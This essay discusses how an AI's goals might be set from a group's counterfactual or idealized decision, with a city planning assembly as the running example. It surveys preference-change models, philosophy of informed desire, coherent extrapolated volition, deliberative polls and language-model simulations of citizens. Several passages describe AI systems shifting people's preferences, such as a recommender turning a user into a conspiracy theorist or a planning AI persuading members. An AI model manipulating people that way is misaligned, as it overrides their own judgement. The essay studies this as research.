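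**Closest world.** Here the juror lets the observations change too, but changes as little as possible to get a world that makes sense. In that world there was no brawl, the journalist and the judge said nothing about one, and RM has no tattoo. The planning AI would likewise imagine a meeting with no briefing and no quotations from it in the minutes. This gives sensible answers, but it requires a measure of the distance between worlds, which Armstrong leaves for later. The choice of measure matters for the assembly, because leaving the members' desks empty might change the fewest facts, while putting staff papers on them would be closer to how the assembly used to work.

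**Closest model.** Some facts are too entangled with what a person knows for them to suppose the facts false. Armstrong imagines that the juror is RM's old friend, who watched him plan the brawl and has videos of it. Similarly, most people can suppose that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago, but a palaeontologist whose life's work points to 66 million will struggle. The friend can instead reason as an ordinary juror would about an ordinary defendant. The planning AI knows its own influence in detail and would have to set aside three years of conversations. It could instead use a simpler model of fifty members, their parties, the districts they represent and a normal set of staff papers, though the simpler the model is, the less it includes about this particular assembly.

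According to Armstrong, which model to use depends on why somebody wants the counterfactual. The judge wants a fair trial, so the conspiracy reading is wrong. The city has two purposes that favour different models. If it only wants to stop the AI from gaining by persuasion, a crude model will do, provided that the AI cannot change the model. If it also wants the members' own judgement to guide the AI, the model has to keep what the members know and care about, including things they learned in the last three years.

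A reader of the post objected that this leaves most of the difficulty in the last step, since a program still has to find the model that people would consider common sense. Another reader suggested showing a separate subagent only the observations on an approved list. The city could build one that sees staff papers and past votes but nothing the AI wrote. This is easier with a subagent because a developer can withhold the records, while people can't forget on command. Somebody still has to compile the list, and last year's votes are hard to classify because the AI briefed the members before they voted.

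### Preferences that change with the AI's acts

Carroll and colleagues' model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, gives the absence counterfactual a formal counterpart that allows opinions to change over time. Each step t has a state of the world, s, and a cognitive state, θ, which includes anything in a person's mind that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI takes an action, a, which affects the next values of both s and θ. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same event can score well under one cognitive state and badly under another. They mostly consider one person, but suggest that θ could also stand for the combined preferences of a collective.

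The baseline in this model is the inaction policy, π_noop, under which the AI always does nothing. Natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the sequences of cognitive states the person would go through under that policy. An AI influences the person if its policy produces a different distribution, whether through deliberate persuasion or accidental side effects. "Natural" here means only "without this AI", so a person's natural evolution may still include heavy influence from advertising.

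Their natural-shifts objective tells the AI to choose the policy π that maximises:

E_π [ Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

The states and actions are the ones that actually occur, but the probabilities of the person's cognitive states come from an imagined world in which the AI did nothing. The AI therefore scores each real event by the opinions the person would have held at that time without the AI's influence. Unlike a goal taken from a single imagined vote, this standard can change at each step as the person would have changed.

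The example of Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, shows the difference this makes. Besides his ratings of a push (−100 before his conversion, 100 after it), the full model includes his ratings of doing nothing, which are 10 in his natural state and −100 once converted. If the system does nothing at any step, he returns to his natural state. Over three steps, the totals are:

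| What the system does | Scored by Bob's opinion at each moment | Scored by the opinions he would have had without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, three times | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 30 |
| A push, three times | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | −300 |

Under the natural-shifts objective, the system doesn't push Bob. That seems right, but it follows from counting only the preferences of his natural self. The paper calls a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because his natural self wants the system never to push him, his converted self wants it always to push him, and the reward values alone don't determine which self should count.

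Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a second example that has exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want a nudge while she is tired, but once energised she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with the influenced self this time. The natural-shifts objective treats Diana just as it treats Bob, so the trainer doesn't nudge her. If the right answers for Bob and Diana differ, no rule based only on the mathematical structure can get both right.

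### A fixed goal that still changes people

As with any uninfluenceable goal, an AI with this objective may still have a reason to change the actual person. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's great ambition is to become a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, and his AI assistant could motivate him, but he would hate living as a poet.

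Under this objective, the assistant scores every step by the reward function Derek would have if the assistant did nothing. In that case he would remain an ambitious man who writes no poetry, and the ambitious Derek's reward function gives a high score to being a poet. The assistant therefore pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. The actual Derek now rates his life at −10 per step, but his rating doesn't count because the assistant uses only the reward function of the Derek who never became a poet.

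The objective fails in the same way with clickbait. In the paper's example, a user enjoys their first piece of clickbait and then becomes disillusioned. The recommender scores every piece by the opinion the user would have if they had never seen any, so it serves clickbait at every step. Because a recommender has to show something, the researchers counted ordinary news as "doing nothing" and conceded that this was somewhat arbitrary.

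For the city, this means the imagined members never live under the AI's plan. Perhaps they would have voted for rail, and the most effective rail plan closes the central streets to cars. The real members may come to detest the closures, but the imagined members still favour rail because nobody has closed their streets.

An obvious repair is to forbid all influence. Carroll and colleagues test a version in which the AI may choose only policies that reproduce the natural reward evolution exactly. This spares both Bob and Derek, but in most of their examples it leaves doing nothing as the only optimal policy. A city could hardly use such a rule, since any transport plan that people notice will change what they think about transport, and the rule would therefore forbid most planning.

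### When the trend without AI is harmful

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting influence rather than forbidding it. Their *Constructive Alignment* treats alignment as a matter of governing how people's preferences develop. The AI pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits how far the AI may set a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values against one another.
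- Reflective endorsement requires that the person, looking back at the end, does not strongly regret what happened.
- Bounded influence limits how much and how fast the AI may shift preferences.
- Epistemic integrity requires that the AI does not, on average, make people's factual errors worse where those errors shape what they want.
- Empowerment under uncertainty tells the AI to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want.

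Bounded influence is the constraint that needs a baseline. If π₀ is the baseline policy and d measures the distance between two preference states, the shift at step t is:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

No single shift may exceed a maximum, and the total of all shifts may not exceed a budget, B. The baseline here restricts the AI's methods rather than setting its goal. A tight enough limit would stop the assistant from turning Derek into an unhappy poet, while a looser one would let a transport plan change some opinions.

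The formula compares averages, so when θ stands for a group, it can miss changes within that group. If θ is the assembly's average enthusiasm for rail on a numerical scale, an AI could push half the members towards rail and half away from it without moving the average. A city that wanted to prevent polarisation would have to track the whole spread of opinion.

Staying close to the baseline does not mean holding people still. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate 1,000 people, each with an AI assistant that keeps a running estimate of its user's values and pulls the user towards it. The estimate is always slightly out of date, so the pull is backwards. Meanwhile social conditions drift, and people adjust to them by learning. The paper derives how far a user ends up behind a steady drift:

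lag = (α + λ) / (λw) × speed of drift

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast its estimate updates and w is how fast the person learns. With the paper's defaults (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), a user trails by 40 steps' worth of drift, while a "free user", for whom α is zero, trails by 20. So an AI that anchors people to their old values is also influencing them. For the city, a vote from three years ago can't replace the vote the members would hold now if they had never had the AI.

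The free users do better in this model partly because of how it defines success. It assumes that one set of values best fits the social environment, and it gives people higher scores the closer their values are to that set. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a social process can sometimes be morally necessary, but their measure of utility does not capture such cases.

Kanwal and Tran argue that a no-intervention baseline suits the purpose of limiting manipulation, but is not enough where people's preferences are already developing in ways that reflect structural harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence. Suppose the city has routed its new roads through the same poor districts for decades, and the residents have stopped objecting. Without the AI, the assembly would probably vote to do it again. An AI that takes its goal from that vote would continue the pattern, and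 one that must stay close to the baseline could do little to change the members' minds. Kanwal and Tran write that intervention may be needed in such cases to preserve people's agency.

This is a strong objection to assuming that the AI's absence is harmless, but the proposal does not say how to identify a harmful trend. Kanwal and Tran leave open both the baseline policy and the size of the influence budget, and say that choosing them involves empirical assumptions and moral commitments. They do suggest that the right comparison depends on the setting. Minimal intervention may suit some systems, while an educational AI might be compared with a human tutor, who is supposed to change what pupils think. In the city example, the comparison would be with an experienced human planner, who might well begin the briefing with a map of where the last ten roads went.

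## What the group would decide with better information

The idealized counterfactual bases the AI's goal on how a group would vote under improved conditions, such as having better information. For example, an assembly might see the planner's map before it votes and learn something it would otherwise have missed.

The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) gives one reason to look past people's actual opinions. It criticises the view that an action is wrong for you whenever you disapprove of it. If that were so, nobody's moral opinions could be mistaken, and reflecting on them would be pointless. The same problem arises if an assembly's will is defined as whatever it votes for. If a misprint in the rail budget led its members to vote for roads, they would have no ground for saying afterwards that they had got it wrong.

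### Rousseau's citizens, who do not confer

In the chapter *Whether the General Will Is Fallible* of *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguishes the will of all, which is the sum of what citizens want for themselves, from the general will, which considers only the common interest. He thinks a people always wants its own good, but others can deceive it about what that is. He argues that if the people had adequate information and the citizens did not communicate with one another, their many small differences would always add up to the general will, and the decision would always be good.

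The idea is that private interests cancel out. One member gains from a station near her house, and another loses his parking space. Across enough members, these gains and losses offset each other, leaving only what rail would do for everyone.

Factions interfere with this cancelling. Suppose 36 of the 50 members prefer rail and 14 prefer roads, but all 14 belong to a party of 26 that votes as a bloc. The party chooses roads by 14 to 12, and its 26 votes for roads then beat the other 24 for rail. Rousseau would ban such associations if he could, so that "each citizen should think only his own thoughts". Failing that, he wants many of them, of equal size.

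His version gives the citizens more information and stops them from talking to each other, but leaves their interests and ability to reason as they are. It deals better with private interests than with shared mistakes. If all fifty folders contain the same wrong estimate, keeping the members apart won't correct it, so the quality of the decision depends almost entirely on what counts as "adequate information".

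### A better-informed self

Twentieth-century philosophers asked a similar question about individuals. Roderick Firth's answer, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), relied least on actual people. He held, roughly, that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows and can vividly imagine every non-moral fact, has no personal stake, and is consistent and dispassionate, but is otherwise a normal human being. An AI that followed the observer would not need to know the assembly's preferences.

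Full-information theories hold that something is good for a particular person if that person would want it once they fully understood it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces these theories to John Stuart Mill's test of what people prefer when they are fully acquainted with both options, and to Henry Sidgwick's idea of a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual".

Richard Brandt's version, which Velleman (1988) describes in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, tests desires by a process called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind all the relevant information to see whether a desire survives. The information comes from the science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. The process is "value-free", so nobody tells the person what to want. A group member who dreads trains because of a crash in her childhood would go through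 the safety records until her aversion either faded or proved stable.

Peter Railton added another step in *Facts and Values* (1986). He asks what your fully informed self, free of errors in reasoning, would want your actual self to want. Norlin (1995), in a review, calls this informed self the "Ideal Advisor". The extra step matters because informed people may want things that are useless to the uninformed. A fully informed assembly would not commission a traffic survey, since it would already know the result, but it might well advise the real assembly to commission one.

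Full-information theories appeal partly because they keep a person's good connected to the person. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, asks why anyone should take an interest in their own good if it might have nothing to do with their motivations. A city's residents could likewise ask why they should care about a plan made in their name if it might have nothing to do with what they want.

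### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extended the idea to the whole of humankind and proposed it as the initial goal of a superintelligent AI. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in the sense that matters for helping him, is for box B. The proposal then improves people in several ways:

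- If they "knew more", they would have the facts, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- If they "thought faster", they would reach in a moment what another week of thinking would have shown them. The phrase also covers thinking more intelligently.
- If they "were more the people we wished we were", they would act on the character they aspire to. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the wish, so it does not count as his volition.
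- If they "had grown up farther together", they would have gone on talking to and influencing one another.

The AI should act where these improved wishes converge and cohere. A strong, consistent preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this is not a majority vote. People also get a say in the method, because the AI must determine whether a person wants a given desire included in their volition before working out what that volition is.

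Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust the result. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, and muddle is how much it contradicts itself. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. In his original rules, the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Later in the essay he drops these rules from the initial design, because they might make a bad one too hard to replace. He still wants the AI to stop and call a programmer instead of guessing when there is too much spread and muddle.

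The five versions change different things:

| Version | What changes | What stays as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Rousseau's citizens | They have adequate information, and they do not confer or form factions | Their interests and reasoning |
| Firth's observer | One impartial judge, who knows and vividly imagines all the facts, replaces everyone | Ordinary human nature in other respects |
| Brandt's patient | The person takes in the available evidence vividly and repeatedly | Whatever desires survive the process |
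| Railton's adviser | An informed self, who makes no errors, gives the advice | The actual person, for whom the advice is meant |
| Yudkowsky's humankind | People have better knowledge, thought and character, and a longer shared history | Their starting points and their say over which changes count |

The last version is also the hardest to specify. The forum post *Counterfactual do-what-I-mean* suggests telling an AI to "implement CEV", where the words mean whatever a pure learning algorithm would have taken them to mean. The post concedes that people do not yet know what such words mean outside familiar situations, so the algorithm would also have to extrapolate their meaning.

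### Can anyone compare every option?

A group of articles from 1988 to 1995, by David Velleman, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and David Sobel, doubted that a fully informed person is possible at all. Sobel looks back on their shared objection, which can be set out in five steps:

1. An informed preference has authority because it rests on an accurate grasp of what each option would be like.
2. For some options, no description gives that grasp. The person has to live through them.
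3. Nobody can live through them all in turn, because earlier experiences change later ones.
4. Erasing the person's memory between experiences keeps each one fresh, but then nobody remembers them all and can compare them.
5. So no single person could have the required grasp of every option, and there is nothing that the fully informed person would prefer.

Sobel illustrates the third step with a first kiss. Someone who has already had many kisses can't find out what a different first kiss would have been like.

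Defenders can resist the second step by noting that Bernard Williams asked only that people have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that they imagine their options accurately. Neither requires a person to have lived every life. Defenders can answer the fourth step by letting the person get all the memories back at the end. This helps less than it seems to, because the remembered verdicts may conflict, as when a contented nun and a contented banker each judge the other's life. A defender can also accept part of the conclusion and say that some lives can't be ranked, but most everyday choices can. Sobel himself still thinks that informed-desire accounts are the most plausible theories of well-being available, although he does not claim to have removed this objection.

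The objection is fairly mild for the city, because most members can find out what a forty-minute train journey is like by taking one. It is much more serious for extrapolated volition, which would have to compare whole futures that nobody has lived in.

Rosati (1995) raises a problem about identity in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Someone choosing between a religious and a secular life would become a different person in each. They have to compare what those two people would love and hate, and each of those people would value some of what they chose. There may be no neutral self who can judge between them.

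Removing people's limitations can also remove the source of what they value. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's earlier claim that the limits full information removes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Suppose a member wants a timetable simple enough to follow after a night shift. A version of her who remembers every departure and never gets tired might see no use for it. Railton's adviser would take her limits into account, since he advises the tired woman about her own life, but an AI that simply polled the improved members would not.

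Rosati also denies that the informed self has authority over the actual one. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati objects that the theory identifies people with their current motivations, although their ideals may conflict with those motivations, and so it cannot properly address the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals can count as part of their motivations. Yudkowsky includes ideals in much the same way, through his clause about the people we wish we were. Under both approaches, somebody still has to decide what happens when an ideal conflicts with a strong desire, and ordinary factual information won't settle that.

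Velleman objects that the same fact can be presented in words, figures or pictures, and each may move a person differently. The city can describe deaths on its ring road as twelve a year, as one for every several million journeys, or with twelve photographs. Brandt asks for vivid representation, but all three can be accurate and at least two can be vivid, so the facts don't determine which form the patient should use. A defender might suggest using every form, but the patient would still have to see one first, and the order may affect their response.

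### Why improved opinions should count

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises a more basic problem, which applies even if a fully informed person is possible. Sobel presents the argument through an analogy with a watch. People replace a watch's batteries because they want it to show the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, they would have no such reason to replace the batteries. Full-information theorists say that a person's good depends on the person's desires, so they need to explain why those desires should be improved. If they answer that improved desires get things right, something other than desire seems to be setting the standard.

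Sobel replies that there is an independent fact to get right, which is what the option is really like. Someone who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Correcting her picture makes her desire more truly a desire for the marriage she would actually have. Sobel compares this to testing which ice cream somebody likes best. Testers can clean the palate between flavours and vary the order of tasting without first deciding which flavour ought to win.

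Enoch did not accept this. In his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he again points out that these philosophers privilege some of our responses over others.

The reply does seem to work for the misprint in the rail budget, since a vote against rail at the wrong price is hardly a vote against rail at its real price. It covers much less of what Yudkowsky adds. A forecast can tell the members what the trains would be like, but making the members kinder, or letting them grow up together for another century, does more than inform them. Those changes need a different defence, and Yudkowsky's is that people already want to be better than they are and would regret what they did if they improved later.

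### Informing people separately or together

All of these objections would apply even to a single person. A group raises the further question of whether its members should hear the information alone or together. Rousseau wants them to hear it alone, while Yudkowsky wants them together and says that nobody should extrapolate the person you would become "alone in a padded cell". He thinks social contact contains forces that make people nicer, and adds that the extrapolation might leave out other social forces, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television.

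The same briefing can lead the city to different votes, depending on whether members decide separately or meet first. Suppose thirty members each know of one bridge in their own district that is too low for the new trains. Each assumes it is the only one, considers it a small expense, and votes for rail. If they meet first, they discover that there are thirty such bridges and vote for roads.

A full-information theorist can reasonably reply that the separate briefings were incomplete, because informed members would have known about all thirty bridges. The meeting only supplied facts that the briefings should have included.

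The answer doesn't cover everything that happens in a meeting. Suppose every member has the complete list of bridges and, after reading it on their own, they favour roads by 26 to 24. The chair of the transport committee then speaks for rail. She adds no new facts, but two road supporters trust her judgement and change sides, so rail wins by 26 to 24. They might have failed to think for themselves, as Rousseau would say, or they might have been sensible to defer to someone with thirty years of experience. Designers who give the assembly "better information" still have to decide whether its members also hear the chair speak.

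Existing deliberative polls give participants both information and discussion with each other, so a change of opinion does not by itself show which of the two caused it.

### The same briefing in two orders

The road/rail assembly from earlier voted for whichever side briefed it first. To see whether better information would prevent this, suppose that the engineers and the residents give complete and accurate briefings, every member hears both, and the two possible sessions differ only in who speaks first.

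Twenty-two members favour roads and eighteen favour rail, whether they hear the engineers or the residents first. The other ten adopt the first measure of success they hear and judge everything afterwards by it. The engineers measure success by minutes saved, and the residents by how many households can reach a hospital without a car.

| How the members hear the briefings | Votes for roads | Votes for rail |
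|---|---|---|
| Engineers first | 32 | 18 |
| Residents first | 22 | 28 |
| Separately, with half of the ten hearing each order | 27 | 23 |

Nobody in any of these sessions lacks a fact, so "what the assembly would have decided with full information" has no single answer yet.

The last row uses the method of the ice-cream test, mixing the orders so that neither side gains by speaking first. Roads wins the mandate here, but the method produces a winner only because the other forty members were unevenly divided. If they had split twenty to twenty, the mixed session would have ended in a 25–25 tie. The method also works only while the ten stay apart. If they compare notes afterwards, they will notice that they have been using two different measures, and the argument that follows could have any outcome.

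The members also cannot hear both sessions and choose between them, because they would come to the second having already heard the first. This is the same problem as with the first kiss. Erasing their memories between sessions would create two assemblies with two mandates, neither of which had been through both sessions.

Railton's condition that the informed self makes no errors may help more, because letting the first speaker choose the measure sounds like an error. Correcting it would recover any settled preference that the first speaker overrode, just as correcting a confusion of minutes with hours would reveal how the ten would otherwise have voted. But minutes saved and access to a hospital are both reasonable ways to judge a transport plan, and without the influence of the order, the ten may have no settled preference between them. Then there is no uncorrupted vote to recover, and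 the theorist has to choose a measure for them. It may be impossible to tell the two cases apart from the votes, since both can produce exactly the same votes in every session.

Each of the two assemblies would also approve of its own result, much as the natural Bob and the converted Bob each stood by his own preferences in Carroll and colleagues' example. Many people would discount the converted Bob's opinion because of how he came to hold it. The assemblies are harder to judge because both were briefed honestly.

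### When to stop

A designer also has to say how much information is enough. In the simplest case, the vote changes a few times as the members learn more and then settles. But suppose most members favor rail after two weeks of hearings, a study of the rail operator's debts turns the majority against it in the fourth week, and a flood map of the ring road turns the majority back to rail in the sixth. Each change follows from a true and relevant fact. It would be practical to stop once a week passes without a change, but new information could still change the majority the following week.

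Brandt limits the information to the science of the day, which at least gives an end point. Loeb objects that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on the date. The city's informed will would change whenever somebody published a better flood map, even if the river and the residents stayed the same. Dropping the limit avoids this, but then the informed will depends on facts that neither the AI nor anyone else has.

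In principle, if the supply of facts is endless, their order can change the group's decision even when members have perfect memories and no bias. Suppose each new fact changes support for rail by a fixed amount, regardless of what came before: up by 1, down by 1/2, up by 1/3, down by 1/4 and so on without end. Support settles at about 0.69. If the same facts are presented with two against rail after each one in its favour (up by 1, down by 1/2 and 1/4, up by 1/3, down by 1/6 and 1/8, and so on), every fact is still included, but support settles at about 0.35. If rail needs 0.5 to win, it wins in the first order and loses in the second. With a finite list of facts and fixed effects, the order would make no difference, so real order effects must come from how people take information in.

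Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might lead extrapolation to different results, each best by its own standard. He is content with any of them as long as people end up in a "Nice Place to Live". That tolerance is easier to share when the alternative is extinction. A group choosing between acceptable options, such as a city that would be happy with either roads or rail, still needs to know which one to pick.

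The distance measure is a reason to stop earlier. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how a simulated grid of cells will develop. The hunter-gatherer would struggle to recognise the computer scientist's wishes as an improvement on his own. Yudkowsky says that people who help a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He thinks a powerful AI needs different precautions, but the city could adopt the rule for helping a friend. The planning AI would correct the misprint and the missing bridges, which the members would accept at once, but it wouldn't change the members' characters. This makes the imagined assembly easier to recognise, though it doesn't resolve the case of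 the ten members who follow the first speaker, since either result would be easy to explain to them.

In the assembly's case, the AI can look for decisions that stay the same however the deliberation is run. Suppose at least forty members vote to keep the central station open regardless of who speaks first and whether the hearings last two weeks or six. The AI could treat keeping the station open as part of the informed will and return the choice between roads and rail to the assembly.

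## Estimating a decision that was never taken

To find out which decisions stay the same however the deliberation runs, the planning AI would need the results of deliberations that never happened. Researchers have tried to estimate such results by using surveys to predict how people would vote if they knew more, by giving a sample of real people the time and information to deliberate, and by having language models play the citizens. All three methods assume there is a true value to estimate.

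### Predicting informed votes from a survey

Political scientists use the term "enlightened preferences" for the views people would hold if they knew more about politics. Estimating them takes only an ordinary survey that records how people voted, who they are and how much they know. The researcher then does three things:

1. Fit a statistical model that predicts each person's vote from traits such as age, income and party, together with political knowledge. The model lets knowledge affect different kinds of people differently.
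2. Set everyone's knowledge to the highest level in the survey and leave their other traits alone.
3. Predict every vote again and add up the results.

In effect, the method assumes that a poorly informed retired teacher would, with more knowledge, vote as well-informed retired teachers already do.

The political scientist Larry Bartels applied this method to American presidential elections in *Uninformed votes* (1996). He tested two reasons for thinking that ignorance does little harm. Voters might use cues and shortcuts to vote as if they were fully informed, or their errors might cancel out across a large electorate, much as Rousseau expected private interests to do. The data supported neither. Over six elections, the average voter's probability of choosing a candidate was about ten percentage points away from the fully informed prediction. Much of this deviation cancelled out in the total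 vote, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better.

According to class notes on the study, posted as *bartels 1996 uninformed votes* (2007) and *bartles 1996 uninformed votes* (2008), Bartels measured knowledge using the interviewer's rating of each respondent on a five-point scale, and he thought more information would probably make some kinds of voter more Republican and others more Democratic. The model therefore needs separate effects for different kinds of voter.

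*Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) places Scott Althaus (1998) and Martin Gilens (2001) in the same line of research. Both studied policy opinions, which are closer to the choice between roads and rail.

Suppose the city surveys 1,000 residents about the two mandates and gives them a short quiz on local politics.

| Residents | Number | In favour of rail |
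|---|---|---|
| Drivers, well informed | 150 | 75 (50%) |
| Drivers, poorly informed | 450 | 90 (20%) |
| Bus users, well informed | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Bus users, poorly informed | 300 | 225 (75%) |

Rail has 450 supporters, so roads would win 55% to 45%. To estimate the informed vote, the researcher gives all 600 drivers the 50% support found among well-informed drivers and all 400 bus users the 60% found among well-informed bus users. That makes 300 + 240 = 540 supporters, so rail wins with 54%. The average resident's predicted support changes by 18 points, but total support rises by only nine points because support among drivers and bus users changes in opposite directions.

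The method can mislead if knowledge is correlated with something else that affects support and that the survey did not measure. Suppose 60% of drivers who live near a planned station favour rail, compared with 10% of those who live elsewhere, however much they know. People near the stations have also had more reason to follow the issue, so they make up 120 of the 150 well-informed drivers but only 90 of the 450 poorly informed ones. This gives the 50% and 20% in the table, even though knowledge has no effect on drivers' support. If the city taught every driver everything in the quiz, 165 of the 600 would still favour rail. Even if the difference among bus users really is due to knowledge, informed support for rail would be 405 in 1,000, or 40.5%. The method predicted that information would give rail the mandate, but rail would actually have lost by more.

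Adding home addresses to the model would fix this mistake. But people who know a lot about politics may also be more curious, more trusting of experts or more attached to a party, and no survey measures every such trait. An experiment in which researchers inform a randomly chosen group would avoid this problem, but only for the facts they teach.

"Fully informed" also means much less here than it did for the philosophers. The top of the scale is a level of knowledge that some real respondents have reached, and a general quiz may not cover the question at issue. If every copy of the rail budget contains the same misprint, the best-informed residents are the most likely to have read it, so setting everyone's knowledge to the maximum spreads the error.

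The answer can also depend on how informed the model assumes voters are. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* estimates votes without specifying in advance how likely each voter is to be informed. In its British application, taking a certain position on social care barely changed the Labour Party's vote share if voters were assumed to be fully informed, and changed it more if they were assumed to be fully uninformed.

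### Asking a sample of people to deliberate

A deliberative poll gives people the information and then surveys them, instead of statistically predicting how they would answer if they had it. James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports that the university's Deliberative Democracy Lab has now run more than 150 such polls. Participants read a balanced briefing, discuss the issue in small groups, and question experts who disagree with each other before they answer the survey again.

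*America in One Room* brought together more than 500 registered American voters in 2019. In the data that Wali and Tayyab (2026) analysed in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, these voters' answers to policy questions moved up or down by an average of about two points on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of that movement would probably occur if people just answered the same survey twice. Group averages often move much less because individual changes offset each other, but average agreement that supporters of the other party "are not thinking clearly" fell from 6.0 to 4.6. Average agreement that they "just don't know enough" stayed at 6.0.

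Opinion can also change a great deal while a poll's headline figure barely moves. In 2017, South Korea asked a citizens' panel whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among panel members who took a side, 57.0% wanted to resume at the start, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day deliberative session. But the undecided share fell from 35.8% to 3.3%, so support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. An AI told to follow the larger side would have had the same goal throughout, while one that needed the support of more than half the panel would have had no goal until the deliberation was over.

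The next step, generalizing from the panel to the public, assumes that a small, representative sample can stand for everyone. Revel and Pénigaud call this the microcosm hypothesis. Chance error is the easiest kind of error to estimate here. With 500 people chosen at random, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 points either way.

Discussion widens the margin of error, because people in the same group hear the same arguments and influence one another. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the group size and r is the correlation between members' answers. If the city puts 500 residents into groups of 11 and the correlation is 0.1, the divisor is 2. The poll is as precise as one of 250 independent people, with a margin of about 6.2 points.

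Other gaps between the panel and the public don't shrink as the sample grows. People who agree to spend a weekend discussing transport may respond to arguments differently from those who decline, even if the two groups match in age, income and initial opinion. If a whole city deliberated, it would also attract advertising and party campaigns that nobody aims at a panel of 500. The organisers choose the options and the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody can make that choice from a "view from nowhere".

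The method also suits an electorate better than an assembly. A sample of residents can show what the residents as a whole might think, but an assembly of fifty has too few members to sample. If all fifty go through the hearings and vote, the city has an actual decision and doesn't need an estimate.

### Having language models play the citizens

In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), which Revel and Pénigaud discuss, a supercomputer briefly interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who should run the country. Researchers can use language models to estimate votes more cheaply, without interviewing anyone. They describe a citizen to the model, ask how that citizen would vote, and repeat this with other descriptions.

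The simulated citizens' assembly in *Utility Engineering* works like this. Mazeika and colleagues drew profiles from American census data, including age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state. They added a party by choosing Democrat or Republican with equal probability. For each of 12,746 questions, a language model answered as six of these citizens, and each one chose between two outcomes, such as two possible government policies. The share of votes for an outcome became the assembly's probability of preferring it:

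p(first outcome preferred) = votes for the first outcome / 6

Four votes out of six, for example, gave a probability of 0.67. The researchers then trained a smaller model to reproduce these probabilities. On questions left out of its training, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

This shows that training can move a model's preferences towards a chosen target, but not that the target resembles what real people would decide. The simulated citizens never heard evidence or spoke to each other, which is most of what a real citizens' assembly does. The researchers also instructed the model not to give Democrats far-left views or Republicans moderate ones, which settled part of the political balance before the voting started.

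Six votes are also very few. If 60% of the simulated population prefer one outcome and the votes are independent, six votes give that outcome a majority only 54% of the time. They tie 28% of the time and favour the other outcome 18% of the time. Training on thousands of questions averages out some of this noise, but a single question about roads and rail would not benefit from that averaging.

### Testing simulations against real panels

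Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, compared simulations with the views of real Korean citizens. They first gave 640 simulated Koreans eight policy questions from national surveys. Across six language models, the average gap from the real answers was 23 to 31 percentage points. The simulated citizens were also too alike. In one of the main models, two simulated citizens of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real people.

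The researchers then tried to reproduce the Shin-Kori poll. For each model, they built 498 simulated citizens from real respondents' records of age, sex, province, occupation and party. The citizens answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments and answered again. They then held three rounds of discussion in 83 groups of six. In a control the researchers call a sealed monologue, each citizen produced the same number of statements but saw only its own.

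The table gives the share in favour of resuming construction, among those who took a side.

| Panel | At the start | After information | After discussion | After monologue instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
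| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
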